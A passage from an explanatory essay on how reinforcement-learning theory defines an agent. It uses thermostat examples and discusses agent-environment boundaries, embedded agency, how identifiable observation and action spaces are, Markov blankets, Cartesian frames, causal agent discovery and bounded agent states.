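To test for this, the researchers trained programs to find a goal in a 13 × 13 grid. Each cell displayed a faint pattern of noise, and the program saw an image of the cells around it. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. In some runs, the shortest path was visible on the grid. The researchers ran each set-up 30 times. The simplest programs had between 16 and 576 weights per action. One with 16 weights and a visible path earned more reward than one with 64 weights and no visible path. Without a visible path, these programs needed at least 256 weights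 to reach the goal at all.

Some of this advantage isn't memory in the ordinary sense, because the researchers drew the shortest path and it recorded nothing the program had done. The programs with fewer weights also received a smaller part of the image, so the comparison mixes the effect of memory with the effect of having less visual input. But following the shortest path can't explain the whole advantage, because randomly drawn paths and geometric landmarks also helped in some cases.

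In another experiment, closer to real memory, each program left a trail that gradually faded, so its observations depended on where it had been. Total reward rose at nearly every capacity, but the test for externalized memory was statistically significant only for programs with 256 weights. The programs received no reward for leaving or using a trail.

Under Sutton and Barto's rule, the trail is part of the environment because the program can't rearrange it at will. This is reasonable, and Martin and colleagues also put the trail there. But the boundary then doesn't separate an agent's memory from the world it acts in. The answer to how much memory a task requires will depend on what the environment stores.

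Testing language models raises a similar issue. A model that acts over many steps needs a harness, software that passes it observations and carries out its actions. Suppose a model scores 60% on a test with a plain harness, and 90% with one that also stores notes on earlier steps and returns them when needed.

If the agent is the model alone, the harness is part of its environment, and the two scores describe one agent in two environments. If the agent includes the harness, they describe two agents in the same environment. Either description is consistent, but "the agent scored 90%" is incomplete without specifying what the agent includes. It makes sense to keep the harness fixed when comparing models, but the score with a product's own harness is more useful for deciding whether to rely on the complete product.

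### Other learners in the environment

The definition also puts every other agent into the environment, as Bob was part of Alice's in the poker game. This works exactly under one condition. Malenfant (2026), in *Reinforcing the World's Edge*, considers a game with several agents and focuses on one of them. If the others follow fixed policies during an episode, one can average over what they might do:

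P(s′ | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) π(b | s),

where b is the others' joint action, π is their joint policy, and the sum is over every b. The result is an ordinary MDP with the same probabilities and expected returns for the agent in question, whatever policy it follows.

Suppose the thermostat's room cools only because an occupant sometimes opens the window. With the heater off, the occupant opens it one time in four, which gives the transition probabilities in the original table. The occupant is part of the thermostat's environment, so if they gradually start opening the window more often, the environment's transition probabilities change, even though the physics of the room and window don't. By the example's arithmetic, constant heating becomes the best policy once the occupant opens the window more than seven times in ten.

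Malenfant gives a limit on how fast other agents' learning can spoil what an agent has learned. The limit applies to patterns that most successful attempts share, such as finding a key before reaching a door. If the other agents learn at a rate η, a pattern that starts with some margin lasts for a number of episodes at least proportional to 1/η. The limit is weaker when success is rare. If only one attempt in ten succeeds, a given change in the overall distribution of attempts can have up to ten times the effect on the successful ones.

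Treating other learners as part of the environment is more accurate the more slowly they change relative to the period of interest, but the definition of an agent doesn't specify that period.

### An agent computed by its world

All of these examples draw a line between the agent and its environment, but the line may be a fiction. A thermostat's chip and a person's brain are physical objects. The world receives their outputs, but it also runs them and can damage or alter them.

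Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, compare the usual framework to dualism, the philosophical view that mind and matter are separate. They concede that the framework has been quite successful as a working hypothesis, but they worry that an agent may take serious risks if it doesn't recognize that something outside it could alter its memory or computer.

They rebuild the framework in two steps. First, they store the agent's program and memory in the environment. At each step the agent proposes its next program, and the environment determines what that program will actually be. Since the environment can now write anything directly into the agent, separate actions and observations are no longer necessary. Second, they have the environment perform the agent's computations as well. The value of a series of programs is then

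V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)].

The sum is over every possible next program πₜ. Here ρ is the probability that the world produces πₜ, u is the utility of the series so far, and γₜ is the weight on that step. The sets A and O no longer appear. A designer chooses only the first program, π₁, subject to a limit on its length, and the world determines the later programs.

Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off depending on their neighbors. An agent might start as a square of cells that includes a particular pattern, its "heart", and have a utility of 1 as long as the heart survives. Patterns moving in from outside could destroy the heart. The heart might also drift away from the original square, and the boundary "may quickly blur or disappear".

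Giving up the interface creates difficulties. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the framework includes no method for calculating ρ, because it assumes nothing about the agent's observations. An ordinary agent can learn about its environment by comparing its predictions with what it observes, but it isn't clear what would replace this comparison without observations. In a paper announced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *New paper* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares found that an agent that treats its future self as an ordinary part of the environment can run into problems of self-reference. In one formal model, naive approaches let the agent put off an important task forever.

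### What the environment function takes for granted

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the same gap using two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, uses only the controller, and can hold the whole game in his mind. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She has no well-defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her world, she can alter herself, and she is made of the same kinds of parts as everything else.

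The environment function e covers every possible action, including those the agent never takes. Alexei can use a function like this to compare his options. Emmy will take only one action, and her decision is another fact about the world. If she knows that she won't take an action, its probability is zero, and calculating the probability of an outcome given that action means dividing zero by zero.

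Demski and Garrabrant use a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill to show what can go wrong. The agent is a program that has access to its own code. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y". If it finds a proof of such a statement where x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

If the program found a proof of the statement "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0", it would take the $5. Both halves of the statement would then be true, the second because standard logic counts a conditional with a false "if" clause as true. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true, and the program can prove this. By Löb's theorem, whenever one can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, one can prove the statement itself. So a proof exists, and given enough time the program finds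 it and takes the $5.

This is a serious problem for a program that reasons about itself in this way, but less so for an outside observer. An observer can disconnect a thermostat to find out what would happen if it left the heater off in a cold room. The agent's difficulty in using the boundary doesn't show that no boundary exists.

Copies also make it hard for an observer to define the environment. Suppose two robots run the same program and have had identical experiences. We get one environment function if we vary the first robot's action while holding the second's fixed, and another if we vary the shared program's choice, which changes both robots' actions. Demski and Garrabrant note that whether Emmy controls one robot or both depends on where she draws the boundary around herself. This ambiguity arises even if no signal passes between the robots, so examining their inputs more carefully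 won't resolve it.

Hutter's ideal agent AIXI is the usual example of an agent that treats itself as separate from its world. According to *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), people usually assume that AIXI would fail if embedded in its environment in the most direct way, but haven't proved it. The paper finds both positive and negative results for one embedded variant.

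### When a boundary is a good approximation

Part of a world can have a precise boundary even if the whole world is made of one kind of stuff. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh et al., 2025) proves this for worlds like the Game of Life. Each cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its eight neighbors, so the next state of a machine built from cells depends only on the machine and the ring of cells around it. The machine's state after k steps depends only on the machine and a ring k cells thick.

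Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if, for some k, the cells in the ring are exactly the machine's inputs, then the machine's surroundings are a POMDP and the machine is equivalent to a policy with an internal state. Over those k steps, the surroundings affect the machine's interior only through its inputs. This answers the claim that embedding rules out a boundary, at least for worlds of this kind.

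The proof doesn't show which parts of the world are agents, because every finite patch of the grid, even an empty one, has a ring through which all outside influence must pass. It also uses a fixed set of cells, so a machine that travels across the grid would leave its boundary behind.

The theorem does suggest a useful test, which is whether anything affects the agent except through the listed observations. If the boiler overheats the room and warps the thermostat's metal strip, the thermostat will respond differently to the same readings. Its history doesn't show why, because the overheating was recorded only as "warm", so its behavior is no longer one fixed function of its history. Adding "very hot" to the list of observations could repair the description, since the warping would then be a response to something in the history.

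The same test clarifies a common complaint, that thinking of something as an agent means assuming its policy never changes. A policy that is a fixed function of history can include ordinary learning, but not changes that bypass the observations. The assumption therefore works well for a robot vacuum cleaner, which runs the same program every day, and badly for a program that engineers keep rewriting. It can also mislead designers. If they think of release as handing control to an unchangeable policy, they may think they have to solve every problem beforehand, and overlook designs that people could keep correcting.

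When something affects an agent's choices but is missing from its observations, an observer can always add it to the list of observations or move the boundary to include its source. For a person, the list might have to include caffeine and head injuries as well as sights and sounds. A boundary is a useful approximation when a short list captures nearly everything that affects the agent's choices over the period of interest. If the list has to describe most of the world, the boundary no longer simplifies anything. Often several short lists work equally well, and choosing among them requires a further principle, such as one based on causal variables, Markov blankets or Cartesian frames.

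## Whether a system's observation and action spaces can be identified

Suppose an observer knows which parts of a house belong to the thermostat and which to the room. The definition still needs an action space and an observation space, which a designer simply writes down. The definition meets the standard of determinacy only if the facts about the system fix these sets too.

### Any two streams will do

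Some agent function and some environment function always exist, whatever the observer records. Take any process that someone can write down as two alternating streams of signals, x₁y₁x₂y₂ and so on. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of the whole record is the product, over every step t, of

P(xₜ | everything before xₜ) × P(yₜ | everything before yₜ, including xₜ).

The left-hand factor gives the probability of the next x after any past, so it is an agent function in the sense of Abel and colleagues. The right-hand factor is an environment function. The argument assumes nothing about the process. (It is elementary, and neither it nor the thermostat examples below come from a source.)

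With the thermostat, this can give the split the designer intended. If the room starts warm, the record "off, warm, off, warm, off, cold, heat, warm" has probability 3/4 × 3/4 × 1/4 × 1 = 9/64. All the randomness comes from the room, since each of the thermostat's choices has probability 1.

Suppose we ignore the thermostat and put one thermometer in the hall and another in the kitchen, counting the hall's readings as actions and the kitchen's as observations. At the first step, both rooms are warm with probability 0.6, only the hall with probability 0.1, only the kitchen with probability 0.1, and neither with probability 0.2. The action is then "warm" with probability 0.7, and the observation is "warm" with probability 6/7 after a warm action and 1/3 after a cold one. These probabilities reproduce the original ones (for example, 0.7 × 6/7 = 0.6), so the hall now counts as an agent with two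 actions.

An environment function is supposed to give what would follow if the agent acted otherwise, so an experiment would expose the difference. If someone warms a cold hall with a portable heater, the kitchen probably won't become warm 6/7 of the time, because the boiler was heating both rooms. If someone works the thermostat's relay by hand, the room's response will match the original table. Experiments also fill gaps in the record. The ordinary thermostat never heats a warm room, so its history doesn't show what would happen if it did. Interventions therefore rule out many splits that passive observation allows, but they leave more than one.

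### What the best possible data leave open

Imagine an observer with unlimited data who can also force any signal. At least three kinds of difference would remain.

The names of the signals are arbitrary, which is harmless if "heat" becomes "1", but names can also depend on the past. We could call the thermostat's actions "switch" and "stay", where "switch" means the opposite of the last setting. Every record in one vocabulary translates exactly into the other. In the original vocabulary, the ordinary thermostat's choice depends only on the latest reading, while in the new one it also depends on the last setting. Which vocabulary gives the simpler description depends on the system, since a lamp with a push button is easier to describe with "switch" and "stay".

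The observer can also merge signals. Suppose the heater has a "low" and a "high" setting, and the same readings follow with the same probabilities whichever one the thermostat uses. The observer can count these as one action or two. Similarly, if the sensor reports 19, 20, 21 or 22 degrees and the thermostat treats everything from 20 up alike, the observer can count four observations or two. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) represents a decision as a table of the agent's options against the environment's. It treats tables that differ only in their labels as equivalent, and it deletes duplicate rows and columns because acts that always have the same outcomes are in a sense the same act.

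Merged lists of observations and actions describe the thermostat together with its room. In a colder house, "high" might have an effect that "low" doesn't, and a different thermostat connected to the same sensor might respond differently to 20 and 22 degrees. Reward can also prevent two actions from being merged. If "high" costs more than "low", the reward function has to distinguish them even though both lead to the same readings.

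The third difference is the time step. Over two steps, the thermostat picks a setting, receives a reading and picks again. A single action covering both steps must specify the first setting and a rule for choosing the second after "cold" or "warm". There are two first settings and four possible rules, so the new interface has eight actions. It also has four observations, each a pair of readings. In the original room, heating always leads to "warm", so after "heat" it doesn't matter what the rule specifies for "cold", and merging equivalent actions reduces the eight to six. Six actions and four observations therefore describe the same thermostat as two actions and two observations. The discount rate per step changes from γ to γ².

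Fixed renaming and merging are minor, because observation and action sets that are unique apart from these still count as identifiable. Grouping time into different steps matters more, because it changes how many actions there are, what counts as one decision and how far into the future rewards carry weight at a given discount rate.

All of this assumes that the observer can record the actions. Someone watching a video of a robot may see only the results. Schur (2026), in *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, asks when one can recover actions that nobody recorded. Each demonstrator d has a policy, and the probability of the next observation o′ is an average over the hidden actions:

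p(o′ | o, d) = Σₐ π_d(a | o) p(o′ | o, a).

Suppose a warm room stays warm with probability 7/8. The heater might be on half the time, with the room staying warm with probability 1 when it's on and 3/4 when it's off, or there might be a single action that keeps the room warm with probability 7/8. We can't tell which from one demonstrator's record. Schur proves that if the demonstrators vary enough and the probabilities satisfy a rank condition, the data determine both the policies and the effects of the actions, apart from the actions' names. The names might still be permuted differently in different states. If the states form a connected space and the effects vary continuously across it, the permutation is the same in every state, and a small amount of labelled data is enough to identify it. The thermostat's room has only two states, so continuity doesn't help there.

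*On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) describes how methods can go wrong when they use one model to infer an action from the scenes before and after it, and another to predict the later scene from the earlier one and the action. If nothing limits the set of actions, the inferred "action" can be the whole later scene, which makes the prediction perfect and the action uninformative. If the demonstrator's policy is deterministic, the second model can predict the later scene without using the action. An ordinary thermostat has this problem, because a cold room with one is always warm at the next step, just like a room that warms itself.

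Schur's positive result takes the observations as given. It also assumes that the demonstrator's identity affects the next observation only through the chosen action, so the observer must already know where the boundary between agent and environment is.

### One language model with two action spaces

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, a study of reinforcement learning environments, include generated tokens among the possible actions. The 2023 paper on preference relations mentioned earlier counted the model's whole message as one action. Both descriptions fit the same network, because the probability of a message m after a conversation x is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

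π(m | x) = π(t₁ | x) × π(t₂ | x, t₁) × … × π(tₙ | x, t₁…tₙ₋₁).

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 possible actions at the token level. For messages of 500 tokens, there are 50,000⁵⁰⁰ at the message level. (The numbers in this example are only illustrative.)

Whether an action is a whole message or a single token affects credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions were responsible for a reward. Suppose a grader gives each finished message a single reward. If the message is one action, the reward follows it immediately and there is no credit to divide. If each token is an action, only the last one is rewarded immediately. Luo and colleagues describe sparse, delayed rewards of this kind as one of the field's most formidable challenges.

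For the simplest training methods, it makes no difference whether the action is a whole message or a single token. A basic policy-gradient method adjusts the logarithm of an action's probability in proportion to the reward. A message's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is the sum of their logarithms. Rewarding the message therefore adjusts its tokens exactly as if each had received the full reward.

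The two descriptions assign credit differently when the training method estimates values partway through a message. Suppose a model working on a sum has an expected reward of 0.5. It sets the problem up correctly, and the estimate stays at 0.5. Then it writes a wrong digit, the estimate drops to 0.1, and the finished answer earns 0. At the token level, the set-up gets a credit of 0, the wrong digit gets −0.4, and the rest gets −0.1. At the message level, the whole message gets −0.5, so training discourages the correct set-up along with the mistake.

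Treating each token as an action, rather than each message, also changes the effect of discounting. With γ at 0.99 per token, a reward that arrives with the 500th token has less than 1% of its full weight when the model chooses the first token, whereas with γ at 0.99 per message it has its full weight. Discounting therefore gives the model a reason to keep its messages short only in the token-level version.

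A message can count as a single action, without a rule for reacting partway, only because nothing new normally arrives while the model is writing it. If a user interrupts, or a tool returns results in the middle of a message, the later tokens depend on observations that weren't available at the start. This gives an observer some reason to count a new action wherever new information arrives. But when it arrives depends on how people have connected the model to its surroundings, and the network itself is compatible with counting the message as one action or several.

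Luo and colleagues also define the action space very broadly, as any mechanism by which the agent can influence the system's future, explicitly including hidden decisions that affect later computation. By this standard, the reasoning text that Darwin Mobile Agent treats as internal consists of actions, and every intermediate calculation in the network is arguably an action too. This definition may be useful for classifying environments, but it doesn't help an observer tell where an agent's internal processing ends and its actions begin.

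### Changing the world to see what adapts

Besides testing a proposed interface, experiments could show which variables in a system are decisions, which is how Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use them in *Discovering Agents*. Their central idea is that an agent would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

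The method begins with a causal model, a set of variables with arrows showing which ones directly affect which. It then adds a "mechanism" for each variable, which specifies how the variable depends on its causes. In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right (D). Because the floor is icy, the mouse's position (X) is the square it chose with probability 0.75 and the opposite square otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the mouse's utility (U) is 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if it doesn't.

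Going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If an experimenter reduces the chance of cheese on the right to 0.1, this probability falls to 0.3, and the mouse will go left instead once it has had enough trials to learn this. The same happens if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side.

The first algorithm tests for every such dependence by holding all but two variables fixed, varying one of the two and checking whether the other changes. For the mouse, it draws arrows to the decision rule from both the cheese mechanism and the ice mechanism. It then separates what the mouse values for its own sake from what it values only as a means. The mouse would stop adapting to the ice if its position no longer affected its chance of cheese. It would still respond to the cheese mechanism if U had no further effects, but not if D had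 no effect on anything. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow "terminal" if it passes both of these tests.

The second algorithm labels the variable at the receiving end of a terminal arrow as a decision and the one at the sending end as a utility. It assigns decisions and utilities linked by terminal arrows to the same agent. The ordinary causal arrows into a decision variable then show what information the decision uses. (A third algorithm works backwards, from a diagram of decisions and utilities to the mechanisms.)

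Kenton and colleagues prove that their method recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. One is that agents respond optimally to every change. Another is that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way. An experimenter may be able to do that in a computer simulation, but not with a live animal such as a gazelle calf.

The method improves on the chain rule because it would reject the hall as an agent, since changing how the kitchen responds to the hall's temperature would not make the hall adapt. The method also rejects the thermostat, which would go on signalling for heat in a cold room even if someone rewired the heater to cool. Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, because designers who knew about the rewiring would have built it differently. They treat reinforcement learning the same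 way: the training process is an agent, but the frozen policy it produces generally isn't. Butlin's criterion, by contrast, counts the frozen system as an agent.

Someone has to choose the variables before the algorithm can run. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer and the accuracy of its readings. If the model includes all three, the algorithm labels the blueprint a decision and the accuracy a utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the model omits the blueprint, and the utility if it omits the accuracy.

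The number of agents can also depend on which variables the model includes. In an actor-critic system, a critic estimates the reward from each possible move and an actor uses those estimates to choose one. If the model includes the estimates, the algorithm finds two agents, an actor whose actions are moves and a critic whose actions are lists of estimates. A model that omits them contains only one agent, and Kenton and colleagues consider both descriptions accurate. They also report two cases where the algorithm gets the diagram wrong, both of which break one of their assumptions. When a human and a robot have the same utility, the algorithm assigns both sets of decisions to one agent. When an agent's choice affects another agent's utility but not its own, the algorithm fails to label that choice as a decision or the first agent's utility as a utility.

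The method also doesn't find the action space. The mouse's decision variable already had two values, "left" and "right", before the experiments began. The experiments show that this variable is a decision, but they don't show whether the mouse has two options or hundreds of ways to move its legs. Kenton and colleagues ask modellers to choose values that cover every outcome and don't overlap, but many lists of values meet those conditions.

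### Looking for a statistical border

Markov blankets offer a way to search for an interface without choosing the decision variables first. A set of variables b is a Markov blanket between x and y if, once one knows b, x provides no further information about y:

p(x, y | b) = p(x | b) p(y | b).

The free energy principle is Karl Friston's theory of how systems such as living things persist. Researchers who work on it use Markov blankets to mark the boundary between a system and its surroundings. They usually divide a blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. If every agent had exactly one blanket, we could identify its observations with the sensory states and its actions with the active states.

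The thermostat with the unreliable sensor shows one difficulty. Suppose its chip stores the previous reading. The chip is connected to the room only through the sensor and the heater, so the current reading and the heater setting look like a blanket. But suppose the heater is off, the room was equally likely to be warm or cold one step ago, and the sensor now reads "cold". For the room described earlier and a sensor that is wrong one time in ten, the probability that the room is warm is 0.19 if the stored reading is "warm" and 0.01 if it is "cold". The chip's memory therefore provides information about the room beyond what the current reading and heater setting provide, so the equation fails.

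The founding work on the free energy principle assumed that Markov blankets arise from this sort of sparse connection between inside and outside. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) questions that assumption using two standard models of non-equilibrium systems. For the thermostat, including every past reading and setting in the blanket b restores the conditional independence of inside and outside. But those readings and settings are the history in the reinforcement learning definition, and one can't write down that history without already knowing the interface.

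The main criticism of Markov blankets is that finding one involves substantial modelling choices. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) reports critics' arguments that many interesting systems appear to have several blankets, and that the method doesn't suit systems that exchange matter with their surroundings. The paper argues that many of these objections apply only to static blankets, and it develops a method for finding blankets that move and change. This could help with an organism that replaces its cells, or a machine that travels across the Game of Life grid. But anyone using the method would still need a reason to track one blanket rather than another.

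Bruineberg and colleagues make a related objection, which Seth, Korbak and Tschantz endorse in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022). A blanket can be a feature of a scientist's statistical model or a boundary that exists in the world, and it is a mistake to use the first to support claims about the second. *The empire strikes back* (2021) responds that there is only one construct, which researchers apply in two mathematical settings. That may be right about the mathematics, but it doesn't explain why a particular choice of variables should correspond to an agent's real boundary.

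One defence of blankets makes them less useful for identifying agents. *One person's modus ponens* (2022) cites a proof that essentially all systems have blankets as their number of dimensions grows, if one accepts "soft" blankets that don't completely seal off the inside. This answers the complaint that some interesting systems have none. But if nearly everything has a blanket, we can't use blankets to tell an agent from a rock. An observer using soft blankets must also decide how much leakage to allow, as well as which variables to measure and at what scale.

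### Deriving observations and actions from a table

Cartesian frames replace both the signals and the variables with a table of possibilities. A frame has a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a possible world for each combination. In the post *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant says the aim is to derive inputs and outputs instead of assuming them. He illustrates this with someone who may carry an umbrella:

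| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always carry | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Never carry | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry only if it rains | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry only if it is sunny | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

The agent can ensure a fact if some row makes it true in every column, and prevent it if some row makes it false in every column. It controls a fact if it can do both. Here the agent controls whether it has an umbrella, because "always carry" ensures it and "never carry" prevents it, but the agent doesn't control whether it rains.

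The agent can observe a fact if it can make its choice depend on that fact. More exactly, for any two rows, the table must contain a row that matches the first where the fact is true and the second where it is false. With only "always carry" and "never carry", the agent can't observe rain, because neither row has it carrying an umbrella in the rain but not in the sun. The lower two rows add the missing combinations, so with all four rows the agent can observe rain.

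Garrabrant proves that if the table has at least one column, the agent can't both observe and control the same fact. Otherwise it could adopt the contradictory rule "carry an umbrella if and only if I'm not carrying one".

This derives something like inputs and outputs from the table, but doesn't single out one list of actions. The full table also lets the agent control whether its umbrella matches the weather, since "carry only if it rains" ensures a match and "carry only if it is sunny" prevents one. One could take "match" and "mismatch" as the basic actions, and regard "always carry" as a complicated policy. Garrabrant says the framework deliberately favours neither description. The thermostat could have "switch" and "stay" as its actions for the same reason.

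The results also depend on which possibilities the table includes. Garrabrant adds a third column in which a meteor destroys the Earth before the agent is born. The agent then controls nothing, because no row can prevent the meteor and therefore no row determines whether there is an umbrella. The agent can ensure only that, if there is no meteor, it carries an umbrella. Assuming there is no meteor restores the agent's control, but then the observer has decided which possibilities matter. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) extends the framework to several agents and adds a weaker notion, "manageability", for what an agent can ensure if the others behave in particular ways.

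The number of distinct columns also depends on how much detail the table records. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a person who can either ask for chocolate or not. The available fruit is either an apple or an orange, and chocolate may or may not be available. If the table records which snack the person gets, it has four different columns. If it records only how much they enjoy the snack, with 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate, each apple column duplicates the matching orange column, and only two distinct columns remain.

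A Cartesian frame is a table with the agent's options as rows, the environment's options as columns and the resulting worlds as entries. To use one, an observer must already have both sets of options and a description of the possible worlds. The mathematics doesn't favour either side as the agent, since swapping the rows and columns swaps their roles. Frames are most useful for working out what a proposed division between agent and environment implies, including divisions at several levels at once. For example, a company can be one agent, while each employee is another agent whose environment includes the rest of the company.

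### Agents that change their own interface

An observer who identifies the right spaces might need different ones later if the system changes. Suppose a thermostat can detect whether a window is open, and someone then adds a motor that lets it open or close the window. By Garrabrant's theorem, the window's state can't be both observable and controllable in the same frame, so it stops being an observable once the thermostat can control it.

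Gupta uses such shifts to define what it means to build knowledge and to relate reinforcement learning to planning. The shifts fit learning well, but they conflict with the usual formalism, where the observation and action spaces stay the same for the agent's whole life.

A designer can often avoid the conflict by choosing a general enough interface. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) keeps the observation and action sets fixed and gives the example of an agent that uses the web through a computer terminal. Its actions are keystrokes and mouse movements, and its observations are the pixels on the screen. If the agent finds a website that shows live images from a weather station, it has in effect gained a new sensor, but the images still arrive as pixels. This works only as long as everything passes through the terminal, so it would fail if someone wired a camera directly into the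 agent's processor.

Another solution is to include every future signal from the start. The definition Abel and colleagues use allows countably infinite sets, so the observations could be all finite strings of zeros and ones, which would cover the output of any digital sensor. But if the thermostat has no humidity sensor yet, its data can't show that its observation space includes humidity readings. The observer would be stipulating them, just as someone earlier listed "roll" as an action for a rock that never rolls.

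Adding tools to language models is already routine. *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes software that creates test environments for agents that work with files and online services. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and the software uses a language model to write the task, choose the tools the agent can call and set the scoring rules. If the task needs a service missing from its library, the software designs one, builds and tests a mock version, and adds it to the library after the user confirms it. The researchers generated 1,040 environments this way for about $80 in model fees.

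In this system, the software that generates the environments, not the agent under test, adds the tools. The interface is still stipulated, though now mostly by a program. But a model with access to a programming environment could write a tool and then use it, so its later options would result from its earlier actions.

Whether a new tool enlarges an agent's action space depends on the level at which we describe its actions. If a language model's actions are tool calls, giving it a calendar service adds new actions. If its actions are tokens, it could already write the same calls, and only the responses change. That choice therefore also determines whether we count the new tool as a change to the agent or to its environment.

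## What the definition says about the inside of an agent

Once an observer has chosen an interface, the agent function gives the probability of each action after each history, but it doesn't describe how the agent produces the action. A program that calculates probabilities, a simple counter and an enormous lookup table can all have the same agent function. The function may still constrain what is inside the agent, because some behaviour requires memory or information about the world.

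### From histories to states

A real agent can't store and reread an ever-growing history. As *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* points out, it has to keep a summary and update it at each step. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, build this into the definition. They split the agent function into a part that turns the history into an agent state and a policy that turns the state into action probabilities. Every agent function splits this way, because the state could simply be the whole history. The split only becomes restrictive when the number of states is finite. A bounded agent has a finite set of states S, a starting state, and two functions:

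u: S × A × O → S, and

π: S → Δ(A).

The state update u computes the new state from the old state, the last action and the latest observation. The policy π then chooses an action using only the new state. "State" covers everything inside the agent, including its memory, network weights and rules for learning. Abel and colleagues say this description fits every agent anyone has implemented without access to random bits, including DQN and MuZero, a program that learned to play chess, Go and Atari games.

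The bound rules out some agent functions. For example, a thermostat might heat whenever it has had more cold readings than warm ones since it was installed. It has to distinguish a lead of a million from a lead of a million and one, because a million warm readings in a row would cancel the first lead but not the second. A finite number of states can't distinguish every possible lead. But the bound doesn't help separate agents from other things, since the rock on the hillside is a bounded agent with one state.

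The agent function also determines the smallest set of states that could produce the behaviour. In this set, two histories share a state if every continuation leads to the same action probabilities after both. The set is unique apart from the states' names, which is a standard fact about finite-state machines. The real machine may have many more states, and the agent function doesn't show what any of them mean.

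*Simple Agent, Complex Environment* illustrates the second point. It divides the agent's state into three parts: an "aleatoric" state that summarises the current situation, an "epistemic" state that holds what the agent has learned, and an "algorithmic" state for things such as an internal clock. In one example, an agent runs a service station with a fast mode and a slow mode. Its aleatoric state is one bit recording whether a customer is present, its epistemic state consists of value estimates and counts of past choices, and its algorithmic state is the time. The designer can label these parts because they wrote them, but an observer with only the agent function would know how many states the behaviour requires without knowing which part of the state is knowledge and which is a clock.

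### A belief or a counter

A small example shows how little the agent function may reveal about beliefs. Suppose a thermostat's sensor is right 80% of the time, with independent errors, and the room is either cold or warm and stays that way whatever the heater does. The thermostat starts from even odds and heats when its probability for "cold" exceeds 0.9. (The thermostat calculations here and below are illustrations and come from no source.)

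By Bayes' rule, each cold reading multiplies the odds of "cold" by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each warm reading divides them by 4. Only the difference k between the numbers of cold and warm readings matters:

P(cold) = 4ᵏ / (4ᵏ + 1).

One net cold reading gives a probability of 0.8, which is too low to turn on the heater. Two give 0.941, so the heater comes on. A second thermostat could instead keep a count, adding 1 for each cold reading and subtracting 1 for each warm one, and heat when the count is at least two. It stores no probabilities, but it chooses the same action as the first after every history, so it has the same agent function.

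One could reply that the count is a belief in other units, since each count corresponds to exactly one probability. The trouble is that it corresponds to others as well. A thermostat with a sensor that is right 90% of the time and a threshold of 0.95 would also heat at two net cold readings:

| Net cold readings | Belief if the sensor is 80% right | Belief if the sensor is 90% right | Heater |
|---|---|---|---|
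| −1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | off |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | off |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | off |
| 2 | 0.941 | 0.988 | on |
| 3 | 0.985 | 0.999 | on |

You can't tell from behaviour alone whether a count of two means 0.941 or 0.988. The threshold depends on the penalty for a mistake, so this is partly the problem of separating beliefs from reward.

The two thermostats differ inside. The Bayesian one stores the number 0.8. If an engineer changes it to 0.6, each reading counts for less and the thermostat needs six net cold readings before it heats. The counter stores no such number. An agent function doesn't capture this difference, because it only covers responses to observations, and the engineer's change isn't an observation.

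Neither thermostat is a bounded agent, because the count can grow without limit. A chip that stops counting at 10 in either direction needs only 21 states. In a cold room, it would wrongly leave the heater off about once every 262,000 steps in the long run. Limiting memory this way therefore barely affects performance here, and it doesn't settle whether the chip holds beliefs.

### Agents with explicit inference

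In Hutter's ideal agent AIXI, inference is part of the definition. AIXI considers every computer program that could be generating its observations and rewards. A program ℓ bits long starts with weight 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs start with more weight. AIXI then discards each program whose output conflicts with the history so far, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward under the remaining weights, assuming it will keep choosing this way. No computer can run AIXI, because that would require determining the output of every program, including those that never finish.

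The formula that defines AIXI contains beliefs and planning, but the result is still a function from histories to actions. The inference is explicit because of how Hutter wrote the function. Someone given only the finished table of histories and actions would be in the same position as the observer of the thermostat.

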